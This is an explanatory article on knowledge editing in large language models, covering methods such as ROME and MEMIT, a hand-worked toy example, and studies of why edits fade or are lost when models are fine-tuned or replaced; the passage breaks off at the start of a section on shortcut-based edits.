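# Why knowledge edits to large language models are lost when the model is updated, and the cost of repeating them

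## What a knowledge edit is and what a model update does to it

A knowledge edit is a change to a large language model that changes its answer about one fact without changing its other answers. Researchers developed the technique because models go out of date. Training sets a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, from a huge body of text, so the weights don't reflect later events. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which might still assign a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as British prime minister. Retraining the whole model to correct one name costs far too much. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) costs less, but on a single example it tends to overfit, so that reworded questions still get the old answer and unrelated answers change.

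Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) writes an edit as $(s, r, o \to o^*)$, where a new object $o^*$ replaces the old one and the subject and relation stay the same. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the running example (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball → baseball). After this edit, the model should complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball". It should do the same when the prompt is reworded, and it should still give "basketball" for Kobe Bryant.

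Triples have a direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, which makes the lists of edits longer.

### Keys and values in a feed-forward layer

Most editing methods assume a particular account of where a model stores its facts. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token's vector at a time. The feed-forward part has two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix expands the vector, the second shrinks it back, and the model adds the result to the token's existing vector.

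Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this pair of matrices as a memory. Each row of the first matrix is a key that matches some pattern in the text. The corresponding row of the second is a value, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the strength of the match. To test the idea, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that matched each key most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key matched text about television shows, and another matched phrases ending in a range of times. This reading is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as one interpretation of what the layer does.

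Editing methods use a coarser version of this view. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat the whole second matrix $W$ as a lookup table. The key $k$ is the input vector to $W$ when the model reads the last token of the subject's name, and the value $v = Wk$ is the output vector.

Their evidence is an experiment called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer predicted the right answer. Then they restored one internal state at a time to its clean value and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7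 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

This kind of tracing is decent evidence that middle feed-forward layers take part in recalling facts, but weaker evidence about where to edit. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) cites later work by Hase and colleagues, who found that such tracing gives limited insight into the best layer to change.

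### From a new fact to a weight change

Making an edit takes three steps. First, the method finds the subject's key by running the name "Michael Jordan" through the model after each of several random openings and averaging the vectors that arrive at $W$. Second, it searches for the new value, a vector that would make the model answer "baseball" if the layer returned it. These two steps change no weights. Third, it solves for a weight change $\Delta$ that makes the matrix return the new value for that key while disturbing other outputs as little as possible.

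MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, does the third step for many facts at once. In notation close to that of Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, the weight change is

$$\Delta = R\,K_E^T\,(\lambda C_0 + K_E K_E^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_E - W_0 K_E.$$

Here $W_0$ is the matrix before editing. $K_E$ holds the keys of the edited subjects, one column per fact, and $V_E$ holds the wanted values in the same order. The layer currently outputs $W_0K_E$ for these keys, and $R$ is what must be added to that output to get $V_E$. Multiplying $R$ by $K_E^T$ ties each correction to its own key, so the correction for Michael Jordan applies when the text is about him and has little effect otherwise.

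The bracket limits how much the edit changes the model's other outputs. $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$ summarises the keys $K_0$ that ordinary text, in practice a sample of Wikipedia, produces at the layer. Its inverse shrinks the correction in directions that are common among these keys and allows a larger one in directions that are rare. The term $K_EK_E^T$ accounts for overlap among the edited keys, which would otherwise make the corrections add up and overshoot. A higher $\lambda$ gives the old outputs more weight relative to the new ones, so the model keeps more of its old behaviour and fewer edits take hold. Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, with $C_0$ computed as an average over sampled keys rather than a sum.

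The formula is the solution of a least-squares problem. The editor looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|\hat W K_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_E - V_E\|^2,$$

where the first term penalises changes to old outputs and the second penalises missing the new ones. Writing $\hat W = W_0 + \Delta$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta(\lambda C_0 + K_EK_E^T) = RK_E^T$, and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the formula. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 entries and the layer's output has 1,600, so $\Delta$ is a grid of about ten million numbers. MEMIT repeats the calculation in several layers (layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J), each of which supplies part of the correction.

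Every quantity in this calculation comes from one particular model. $W_0$ is that model's matrix. The keys depend on all the layers below it, and the search for the new values runs through all the layers above it. $C_0$ comes from passing text through the same model, which Gupta and colleagues measured at 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J with the original settings. The triple (Michael Jordan, plays sport, baseball) can be reused with another model, but the ten million numbers in $\Delta$ are a correction to this one matrix.

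### The families of editing methods

MEMIT is a locate-then-edit method, which means it identifies the layers involved in recall and directly computes a change to them. Its predecessor ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changes one layer and one fact at a time, and requires the matrix to return the new value exactly. ROME works well for a few facts but becomes unreliable when there are many. When Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT, compared with 50.2% when ROME was applied repeatedly.

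*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection to MEMIT. It restricts the weight change to directions in which the preserved keys $K_0$ have almost no component, so that $(W + \Delta)K_0 \approx WK_0$ and the outputs for those keys barely change. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed its main editing scores on the original three models and got similar ones on Qwen2.5, but AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2.

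Trained editors learn how to turn a correction into a weight change. Fine-tuning on a correction produces a gradient, the direction in which to move each weight, but applying it directly causes the overfitting described above. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, trains small auxiliary networks on many example edits to convert that gradient into a better-targeted change. MEND is very fast once trained, but it handles large numbers of edits poorly, and 10,000 edits on GPT-J left the model almost unchanged. Tan and colleagues' MALMEN uses the same kind of network but combines the separate changes by least squares, which raises the limit to thousands of facts at once.

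Other methods store edits in a memory outside the model's weights. SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), keeps the edits as a list of text. A classifier estimates whether any stored edit applies to an incoming question. If one does, a small second model is given that edit and answers the question. Otherwise, the original model answers as before. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) describes WISE as pairing the model's main memory with a side memory for edits and a router that chooses between them.

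These methods are several years old but are still the standard baselines. *MuEdit* (November 2026) uses ROME, MEMIT, SERAC and AlphaEdit as baselines on Llama 3 8B and GPT-2 XL, and *DynEdit* (October 2026) uses MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

### How researchers score an edit

Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives, or prefers, the new answer on the prompt used for the edit. Paraphrase success is the same measure on reworded prompts. Locality, which some papers call specificity or neighbourhood success, is the share of prompts about other facts on which the model still behaves as it should.

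Most published scores come from two datasets. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for their work on ROME. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact to edit into the model, chosen because the model is unlikely to produce it before the edit. One record changes Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. It includes rewordings of the prompt and prompts about other linebackers, such as Clay Matthews Jr., whose positions should stay the same. The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), uses true facts. Each record has a question with its answer, a rewording of the question and an unrelated question.

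The two datasets define success differently, which matters a lot when interpreting the results. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. On zsRE, the new answer has to be the model's top prediction. Suppose an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, and the edited model then gives golf a probability of 60%, baseball 3% and basketball 2%. The edit passes the CounterFact test because baseball is now more likely than basketball, but it fails the zsRE test, and would fail in actual use, because the model's top prediction is golf.

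A badly damaged model can therefore get a CounterFact score that looks respectable, since comparing two meaningless probabilities is close to tossing a coin. Fang and colleagues used ROME to make 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B and measured 64.4% efficacy on CounterFact and 2.0% on zsRE. Differences between the facts in the two datasets cannot explain the gap, because AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on CounterFact and 94.5% on zsRE with the same model. Suresh and Hariharan's failed edits to Gemma-2 show a similar gap, scoring 45% on CounterFact and 0.4% on zsRE.

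A CounterFact efficacy near 50% therefore need not mean that half the edits are intact. Unedited Llama 3 scores about 8% on CounterFact and 37% on zsRE, where it already knows some of the answers. An update that cleanly restored every old fact would bring efficacy back towards those figures, while one that scrambled the model would push CounterFact efficacy towards 50%.

Even the stricter test can overstate an edit's success when the answer is several tokens long. Some evaluations give the model the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each new one, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared this with letting the model write its own answer, and every method scored lower when the model did so. The locality test on zsRE is also lenient, because its unrelated questions can be about anything, while an edit's side effects usually appear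 on similar subjects, as Meng and colleagues point out.

### Three kinds of update

What an update does to an edit depends on which weights the update starts from.

In one case, somebody trains the edited weights further. For example, a company edits its copy of a model and then fine-tunes that copy to answer customers in a certain style. Training starts from $W_0 + \Delta$ and adds a change $D$, so the layer ends up with $W_0 + \Delta + D$. The edit is still present, but $D$ can cancel part of $\Delta$. Training can also alter the layers below, so that "Michael Jordan" produces a somewhat different key from the one used to compute $\Delta$. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning removes many edits, though far from all.

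In another case, the developer trains its own weights further and publishes the result as a new release. The company's edits were only in the company's copy, so the new matrix is $W_0 + D$, without $\Delta$, and the edit is absent however small $D$ is. (If a developer edits its own model and continues training from the edited copy, the case of further training applies instead. The distinction depends on which weights the training started from, whatever the version number.) Because the new release is closely related to the old one, the company can try adding the old $\Delta$ to the new matrix and test whether it still works.

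A replacement model that was trained separately also lacks the edit, and the old weight change usually can't be copied into it. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 entries and one in GPT-2 XL has 6,400, so a weight change made for one will not fit the other. Even when the sizes match, there is no reason to expect the same subject to produce the same key in two separately trained models.

A knowledge edit is a change to one model's weights, so a set of weights that never received the change does not contain the edit. This follows from the definition and needs no experiment. The closest statement in the literature is Mitchell and colleagues' observation that a trained editor, the tool that makes the edits, is specific to one base model and needs retraining for each new one.

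A newer model may answer correctly without the edit, because it may have learned the new fact from its own training data. In November 2022 Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to put the results of that month's US elections into GPT-J, with 100% efficacy and 94% paraphrase success. A model trained on text from 2023 would very likely have learned those results from news coverage and would not need the edit, so a correct answer from a new release is not evidence that an edit carried over. Training data will not supply a company's unpublished facts, nor will it support an edit that deliberately contradicts most public text. Whoever keeps a list of edits therefore has to test each one on the new model to find out which to make again.

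## One edit followed by hand through a model update

The layer below has two inputs and two outputs, so it is small enough to edit by hand. An update can make an edit to it stop working in much the same ways as in a full model. The layer is only an illustration, and no language model contains one like it.

Let the layer's matrix $W$ be the identity, which returns any vector unchanged. Michael Jordan's key is $(1,0)$ and Kobe Bryant's is $(0,1)$. Suppose the later layers turn $(1,0)$ into "basketball" and would turn $(0,2)$ into "baseball". The edit must then make $W$ return $(0,2)$ for Jordan's key and still return $(0,1)$ for Bryant's.

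### Making the edit

The correction is the wanted output minus the current one, $r = (0,2) - (1,0) = (-1,2)$. The simplest weight change multiplies this correction, written as a column, by Jordan's key, written as a row:

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^T}{k^Tk} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W+\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

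Dividing by $k^Tk$ changes nothing here, since $k^Tk = 1$. Multiplying a matrix by $(1,0)$ picks out its first column, and multiplying by $(0,1)$ picks out its second. Jordan's key now gives $(0,2)$, as intended, and Bryant's still gives $(0,1)$.

Bryant's output stays the same because his key has no overlap with Jordan's. For any input $x$, the edit adds $r\,(k^Tx)$ to the output, where $r$ is the full correction and $k^Tx$ is the overlap between $x$ and the stored key $k$.

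ROME uses a slightly more general formula. Meng and colleagues set $\Delta = \Lambda(C^{-1}k)^T$, where $C$ corresponds to $C_0$ in MEMIT's formula and $\Lambda$ is the correction $r$ divided by $k^TC^{-1}k$. If Jordan's and Bryant's are the only two keys, $C$ is the identity and ROME gives exactly the $\Delta$ above. In a real model $C$ is far from the identity, so the relevant overlap is $x^TC^{-1}k$. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this quantity whitened similarity.

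The toy example omits attention, the non-linear function and all other layers, which in a real model determine which key reaches the matrix. It also takes the value $(0,2)$ as given and puts the two keys at right angles, whereas real keys can overlap even when their subjects are unrelated. Yan and colleagues give the example of Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant, whose keys overlap even after whitening, so an edit to one can affect the other before any model update.

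### The same edit in a replacement model

Each entry of a key is the output of one hidden unit, which is one row of the layer's first matrix followed by the non-linear function. Suppose a developer trains a replacement model that computes exactly the same thing, but with its two hidden units in the opposite order. Jordan's key is now $(0,1)$ and Bryant's is $(1,0)$. The new matrix reads them in the opposite order too:

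$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its outputs match those of the unedited original, so nobody could tell the two models apart from their answers. Adding the old weight change gives

$$W'+\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Jordan's output is still $(1,0)$, so the model still answers "basketball". Bryant's output unintentionally changes from $(0,1)$ to $(-1,3)$, because the old change alters the output for whichever subject has the key $(1,0)$, and in this model that is Bryant.

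The change that works has the same two columns in the opposite order. If $P$ is the matrix that swaps the units, it is

$$\Delta' = \Delta P^T = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Matrix | Output for Jordan | Output for Bryant |
|---|---|---|
| Original, $W$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Original with the edit, $W+\Delta$ | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Replacement, $W'$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Replacement with the old change, $W'+\Delta$ | (1, 0) | (−1, 3) |
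| Replacement with the reordered change, $W'+\Delta'$ | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |

Converting $\Delta$ into $\Delta'$ requires knowing that the units swapped places. An editor who doesn't know this can still get $\Delta'$ by redoing the edit, which means running Jordan's name through the new model, reading off the key $(0,1)$ and multiplying the correction by it.

### Evidence that hidden units have no fixed order

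The swap is an exact symmetry of real networks. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, trace the observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. Reorder the rows of one matrix (and its bias terms, if it has any), reorder the columns of the next matrix to match, and the network gives the same output for every input. The proof takes one line. The non-linear function $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering happens before or after it:

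$$P^T\sigma(PW_1x) = P^TP\,\sigma(W_1x) = \sigma(W_1x).$$

Ainsworth and colleagues point out that only the random seed determines which of the equivalent orders of hidden units a training run reaches. A layer with $n$ hidden units has $n!$ possible orders. The toy has two, so an editor could try both. *Model Merging* (2026) multiplies the factorials for each layer to count the possible orders in a whole network. For a small network with three layers of 512 units, Ainsworth and colleagues get about $10^{3498}$, compared with an upper estimate of $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. A single feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 21,000 digits.

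This problem affects separately trained models. When models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, their hidden units still correspond, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). If a developer trains a new release from the old weights, its units should therefore be in roughly the same order as before, and an old $\Delta$ might still work.

When two models were pretrained separately, ignoring the order can lower accuracy. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) took the diff vector of a fine-tuned image model (its weights minus those of the model it came from) and added it to a model with the same architecture but different pretraining. Accuracy fell on all four image tasks, by up to 22 percentage points, whereas reordering the diff vector first produced small gains. A diff vector from fine-tuning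 changes far more weights than a knowledge edit does, so these numbers don't apply directly to knowledge edits.

The toy example probably exaggerates the damage to other subjects. With only two units, Jordan's old key has to match Bryant's new one, but in a layer with thousands of units, Jordan's old key may not closely match any subject's new key. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) describes separately trained image classifiers so wide (8,192 units per hidden layer in one case) that one model's weights barely respond to the other's internal vectors. If language models behave similarly, a misplaced edit would often have very little effect, good or bad.

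### Why real replacements are harder than a swap

The two models in the toy example differ only in the order of their units, so the correct $\Delta'$ is easy to write down. Real releases can also differ in size, and reordering units can't correct for keys of different lengths. They can differ in depth too, and a model with more layers may have no six layers that perform the same function as the six MEMIT edits in GPT-J.

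Some models have no single matrix to edit. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for experiments, a model that has 48 layers and divides the feed-forward part into 512 small separate networks called experts. The model sends each token to ten of them, plus some shared experts that process every token. An edit about Jordan would have to go into the experts that process his name.

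A different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also change the key. An editing method reads the key at the last token of the subject's name, and two tokenizers can divide the same name differently. "Slovenia" might be one token in the old model and "Sloven" followed by "ia" in the new one. Keys are very sensitive to such differences. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the tokens within subjects' names in Llama 2, the resulting keys were in some cases no more similar to the originals than random keys were.

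Even two models with the same sizes and tokenizer won't have learned exactly the same features. Ainsworth and colleagues note that features can move from one layer to another and that layers can be rescaled. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats permutations as the simplest of four classes of symmetry. Some parts of a transformer also allow rotations and reflections, which can affect an edit's value as well as its key. If the new model's outputs are the old ones rotated by a matrix $Q$, the correct change is $Q\Delta P^T$, and the editor has to find both $Q$ and $P$.

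Two real models usually have no exact $P$, only a best match. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best match from the weights is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their approximate method runs in seconds to minutes, and later work adapts the idea to transformers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that even a good match is no guarantee, because matched units can have incompatible statistics.

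### Further training and key drift

The owner could instead start from the original model with the edit in place, so that the matrix is $W+\Delta$, and fine-tune only the layers below. Every number in the edited matrix would stay the same. If this training rotates Jordan's key by 60 degrees clockwise, from $(1,0)$ to about $(0.5, -0.87)$, its overlap with the stored key falls to $\cos 60° = 0.5$. The edit then adds $(-0.5, 1)$ to the output, half of the intended $(-1, 2)$. The full output is $(0, 0.13)$, far from $(0,2)$.

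An anticlockwise rotation also halves the edit's contribution, but the output, $(0, 1.87)$, is close to the target by coincidence. The rotation has moved Jordan's key most of the way towards Bryant's, so much of the output is now what the layer stores for Bryant.

The same training can also make the layer's output wrong for other subjects. If it rotates Bryant's key by 60 degrees clockwise, the key becomes $(0.87, 0.5)$ and overlaps strongly with Jordan's old key. The layer then returns $(0, 2.23)$ for Bryant, which is roughly the output meant for Jordan, and almost nothing for Jordan.

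Wu calls this movement key drift and separates it from changes to the layer's own weights. Write $W_a$ and $k_a$ for a layer's matrix and a subject's key before training, and $W_b$ and $k_b$ for the same things afterwards. Then

$$W_bk_b - W_ak_a = (W_b - W_a)\,k_a + W_b\,(k_b - k_a).$$

The first term is zero when training does not change the edited matrix, but the second is not. In the clockwise case the second term is $(0, -1.87)$, which accounts for the whole loss. Freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning therefore protects an edit only from changes to the edited matrix. Consistent with this, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that edits disappeared even when only the unedited layers were trained.

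Keys drift slightly even while MEMIT is making an edit. Changing layer 3 alters the input to layer 4, so Meng and colleagues collect the keys again after editing each layer. Nobody does this for an old edit when later fine-tuning moves its key.

Wu's experiments give some idea of how far internal vectors move in practice. In one, he trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on seven tasks in a row, each on word inflection in a different language, such as Northern Sami or Amharic. The training changed only a single set of small added matrices (LoRA), which all seven tasks shared. Wu then compared the vectors entering the model's final output step with the original model's. On mathematics prompts, the average cosine between old and new vectors was 0.89 after the first task, a rotation of about 27 degrees, and 0.45 after the seventh, or about 63 degrees. On programming prompts, it was still 0.93 after the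 seventh task.

Those vectors come from the end of the network, while edits usually go into earlier layers. Wu also measured the inputs to the feed-forward blocks, which are closer to an edit's keys. In the median layer, they had moved by 73% of their original length on mathematics prompts and 30% on programming prompts. If a vector's length stays the same, these shifts correspond to rotations of roughly 43 and 17 degrees, and by the toy's rule an edit would keep about 73% and 96% of its effect. The 60-degree rotation is therefore a severe case, but long training can produce it. Wu's experiments involved no knowledge edits and used a single training seed, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

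In another run, Wu trained only a lookup table that the model reads at its second layer and froze all the other weights. Vectors for the earlier tasks had still moved 26% to 62% by the end of the network. As in the toy example, the later layers of this real model kept all their weights but received different inputs.

A weakened edit can still give the right answer. Suppose "basketball" leads "baseball" by 3 points in the model's internal scores before the edit, and the edit adds 8 points to "baseball", putting it ahead by 5. At half strength the edit adds 4 points, and "baseball" still leads by 1. A rotation of 70 degrees cuts the contribution to about 2.7 points, and "basketball" leads again. An edit can therefore weaken through several rounds of training while still passing the same test, then fail it after the next round.

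Reworded questions start with less of this margin. Yan and colleagues found that, in an unmodified Llama 2, rephrasing the subject, for example as "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia", generally cut the whitened similarity from 1.0 to below 0.4. An edit would probably fail on such rewordings well before it fails on the original prompt.

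## Edited facts compared with facts learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning makes a language model forget some of what it knew, whether or not it has been edited. An experiment therefore has to compare edited facts with ordinary facts in the same model to show that edits are unusually fragile. Wen and Zhang (2025) made this comparison in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* and found that, with most editing methods, edited facts disappeared much more often than facts learned in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text.

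### Fifty edited facts and a hundred untouched ones

Wen and Zhang worked mainly with GPT-2 XL and repeated part of the experiment on Llama 3 8B. For each model they picked 50 CounterFact facts to edit and 100 to leave unedited. For every fact, the right answer was already the model's top prediction, at least 10 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. In GPT-2 XL the two groups started out evenly matched, with the right answer having an average probability of about 41% in each.

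The study compared four editing methods. The baseline, plain fine-tuning on the new fact, changed only layer 1. ROME changed layer 6, MEMIT changed layers 3 to 8, and MALMEN changed the last six layers. Editing continued until every edit worked. MEMIT inserted ten facts at a time, while the other methods inserted one fact into each copy of the model.

The edited copies of GPT-2 XL then went through one of four kinds of fine-tuning:

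- 60,000 samples of web text
- 3,000 true CounterFact statements that the model had previously got wrong
- 25,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative
- 10,000 instructions with model responses

Llama 3 received only the instruction training, with 100,000 examples. Each run stopped at a fixed score, such as 95% accuracy for the film reviews, so that models edited by different methods learned about the same amount. Wen and Zhang also removed training samples that shared content words with the edited facts. For an edit about who developed Windows Mobile 6.5, they removed any text containing "window", "mobile" or "develop". The remaining training data therefore shouldn't have contradicted the edits, and any loss was a side effect of learning something else.

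A fact counted as retained if the first word the model produced, ignoring function words such as "the", was the intended answer. This is stricter than the usual CounterFact test.

### How many facts survived

Editing alone lowered the retention rate of the untouched facts from 100% to about 80%, a surprisingly large side effect. Fine-tuning then changed it very little, whatever the editing method or training task. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned GPT-2 XL without editing it first, about the same share of these facts survived. Apparently, roughly a fifth of the facts were weak enough to be lost in either step, and doing both lost few more than doing one.

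The edited facts did worse under most methods. These are the rates for Llama 3 after instruction training:

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Untouched facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Single-layer fine-tuning | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

With samples of only 50 facts, a rate near 37% or 63% has a margin of error of about 13 points. That is too small to explain ROME's 45-point gap, but it makes the 20-point gap for single-layer fine-tuning less certain, and differences of a few points are not meaningful. A rate based on 50 facts should also be a multiple of 2%, but the reported rates are not, so they may be averages over repeated runs that the paper doesn't describe.

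On GPT-2 XL, the ranking depended on the training task. After training on web text, film reviews or instructions, MEMIT's edits had the lowest retention and ROME's the second lowest. Wen and Zhang attribute the difference between MEMIT and ROME to MEMIT's ten simultaneous edits, which change the model more. MALMEN's edits were retained about as well as the untouched facts on these three tasks, but less well on the structured CounterFact statements, where ROME's edits had the highest retention of any method.

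Wen and Zhang suggest that the format of the training data explains the ROME result. A ROME edit ties the new answer to short prompts in the CounterFact style. Further training on sentences in that style may not affect how the model handles such prompts, while training on web text may disrupt it. Wen and Zhang didn't test this, but one way to do so would be to rewrite the 3,000 statements as ordinary prose. The explanation is incomplete, because single-layer fine-tuning used the same kind of prompt and its edits still held up badly when the model was trained on the structured statements.

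MALMEN's better results are also hard to interpret. It edits the end of the network, while the other methods edit early layers, so its advantage could come from the method or the location. The final rates also don't show that the edits and the untouched facts started at different levels. MALMEN's edits on Llama 3 fell from 100% to 81.5% during fine-tuning, while the untouched facts had already fallen to about 80% before it began and then lost almost nothing. Wen and Zhang warn against treating the two kinds of fact as equivalent for this reason. But the fifth already lost were the weakest of the untouched facts, so the fairer comparison is probably with untouched facts in a model that nobody had edited. Fine-tuning alone removed about a fifth of those too, so by that standard MALMEN's edits faded at a normal rate.

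The stable 80% can mislead anyone maintaining an edited model. A general knowledge test given before and after fine-tuning could show no change even if more than half of the ROME edits had been lost, so the edits need a separate test.

### High confidence did not protect the edits

Right after a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for facts that had not been edited.

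In one example, Wen and Zhang changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The edited model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2% and the runner-up 0.4%. After less than half an epoch of training on web text (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the probability of "Apple" had fallen to 29.7%. It was 12.6% at 0.8 epochs, and by 1.6 epochs "Apple" was no longer among the top three answers.

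The edited facts had a wider lead than the facts learned in pretraining, yet they failed more often after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning weakened all facts equally, the wider lead should have helped the edits survive. Fine-tuning must therefore have reduced support for the edited answers far more than for the others.

### Freezing layers

Wen and Zhang then tested how the loss of edits depended on which layers were fine-tuned. They put ROME and single-layer edits into layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and fine-tuned only the layers above a cut-off of 10, 20, 30 or 40. More edits survived as the cut-off rose. When only the layers above 40 were trainable, edited facts were retained as well as untouched ones. In another experiment, they put the edits into layer 10 and fine-tuned a five-layer window at different positions. Retention was lowest when the window was centred on layer 10. Retention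 of the untouched facts was about the same in every case.

Less training can't explain these gains, because all the runs had to reach the same score, and those with few trainable layers needed more epochs to reach it.

Their explanation is that an edit sits in one layer while a pretrained fact is spread over many. That fits the window experiment well, but the layer-1 experiment shows that an edit can also fail when its weights and its key are both intact. With the first ten layers frozen, the edited matrix can't change, and the subject's key can't drift either, provided the token embeddings were also frozen. Both terms in Wu's formula are then zero, and layer 1 still returns the value that the edit put there. Edits nevertheless failed more often than untouched facts until the cut-off reached 40. In those runs the loss must have come from the later layers, which had stopped turning the edited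 value into the intended answer.

Wen and Zhang acknowledge that freezing limits what the model can learn, makes training less efficient, and doesn't help once edits occupy most of the layers. It may also be unreliable, since Cheng and colleagues got a contrary result when they protected the edited layers, in a study that also appeared as *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025).

Wen and Zhang suggest two reasons why an edited fact would be weaker than one learned in pretraining. A pretrained fact appears in the training data in many different wordings, while an edit usually uses only one. An edit is also confined to one or a few layers. They do not test either reason directly, but other researchers have examined how deep an edit goes.

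### The old fact is often still recoverable

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, investigated whether ROME and MEMIT overwrite the old fact or only suppress it. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and used 3,000 edits to find one small set of positions in the edited matrix that many different edits depend on. Switching off those positions made the old answer more probable than the new one for 68% to 82% of held-out edits, depending on the model and method. On a stricter test, the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

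Switching off part of an edit brings the old answer back. This is not very surprising, because the edit changed only one or a few matrices and left in place whatever the other layers hold about the subject. The same positions also matter for edits about unrelated subjects, which is a more informative finding. When Holmov and colleagues blocked these positions during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

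They trace the effect to attention. The edited layer adds an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so heavily that the original fact no longer affects the output. This would explain the very high probabilities after an edit. It would also fit the layer-1 experiment, because an edit that depends on how later layers respond to its signal could fail when those layers change. The link to the layer-1 experiment is a guess, though, because switching off weights in an edited model differs from training it further.

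In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) got similar results without changing the edited models' weights, across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. A learned addition to the model's input restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80.07% of held-out edited facts. A version made of ordinary text, which anyone could type into a chat window, restored it for 49.0%. The same addition was used for all the facts, so it can't simply have contained the answers.

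Some of this effect may have little to do with editing. The technique also raised factual recall in unedited models, by 53.9% relative to normal prompting, so it partly helps models produce facts they store but don't usually output. Still, if a change to the input can bring a fact back, the edit did not erase it.

Wen and Zhang's models seldom went back to the original answer after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore destroy an edit without restoring the old fact that the edit suppressed. This doesn't fit well with the explanation suggested by the results above, that fine-tuning lifts the suppression and the old fact returns.

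### Edits that ignore the rest of the sentence

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that locate-then-edit methods in general rely on shortcuts. These methods search for the smallest change that makes the model produce a target word. An adversarial attack works in the same way, making a tiny, meaningless change to an input to get the output the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues argue that nothing in the search makes an edit use the meaning of the fact.

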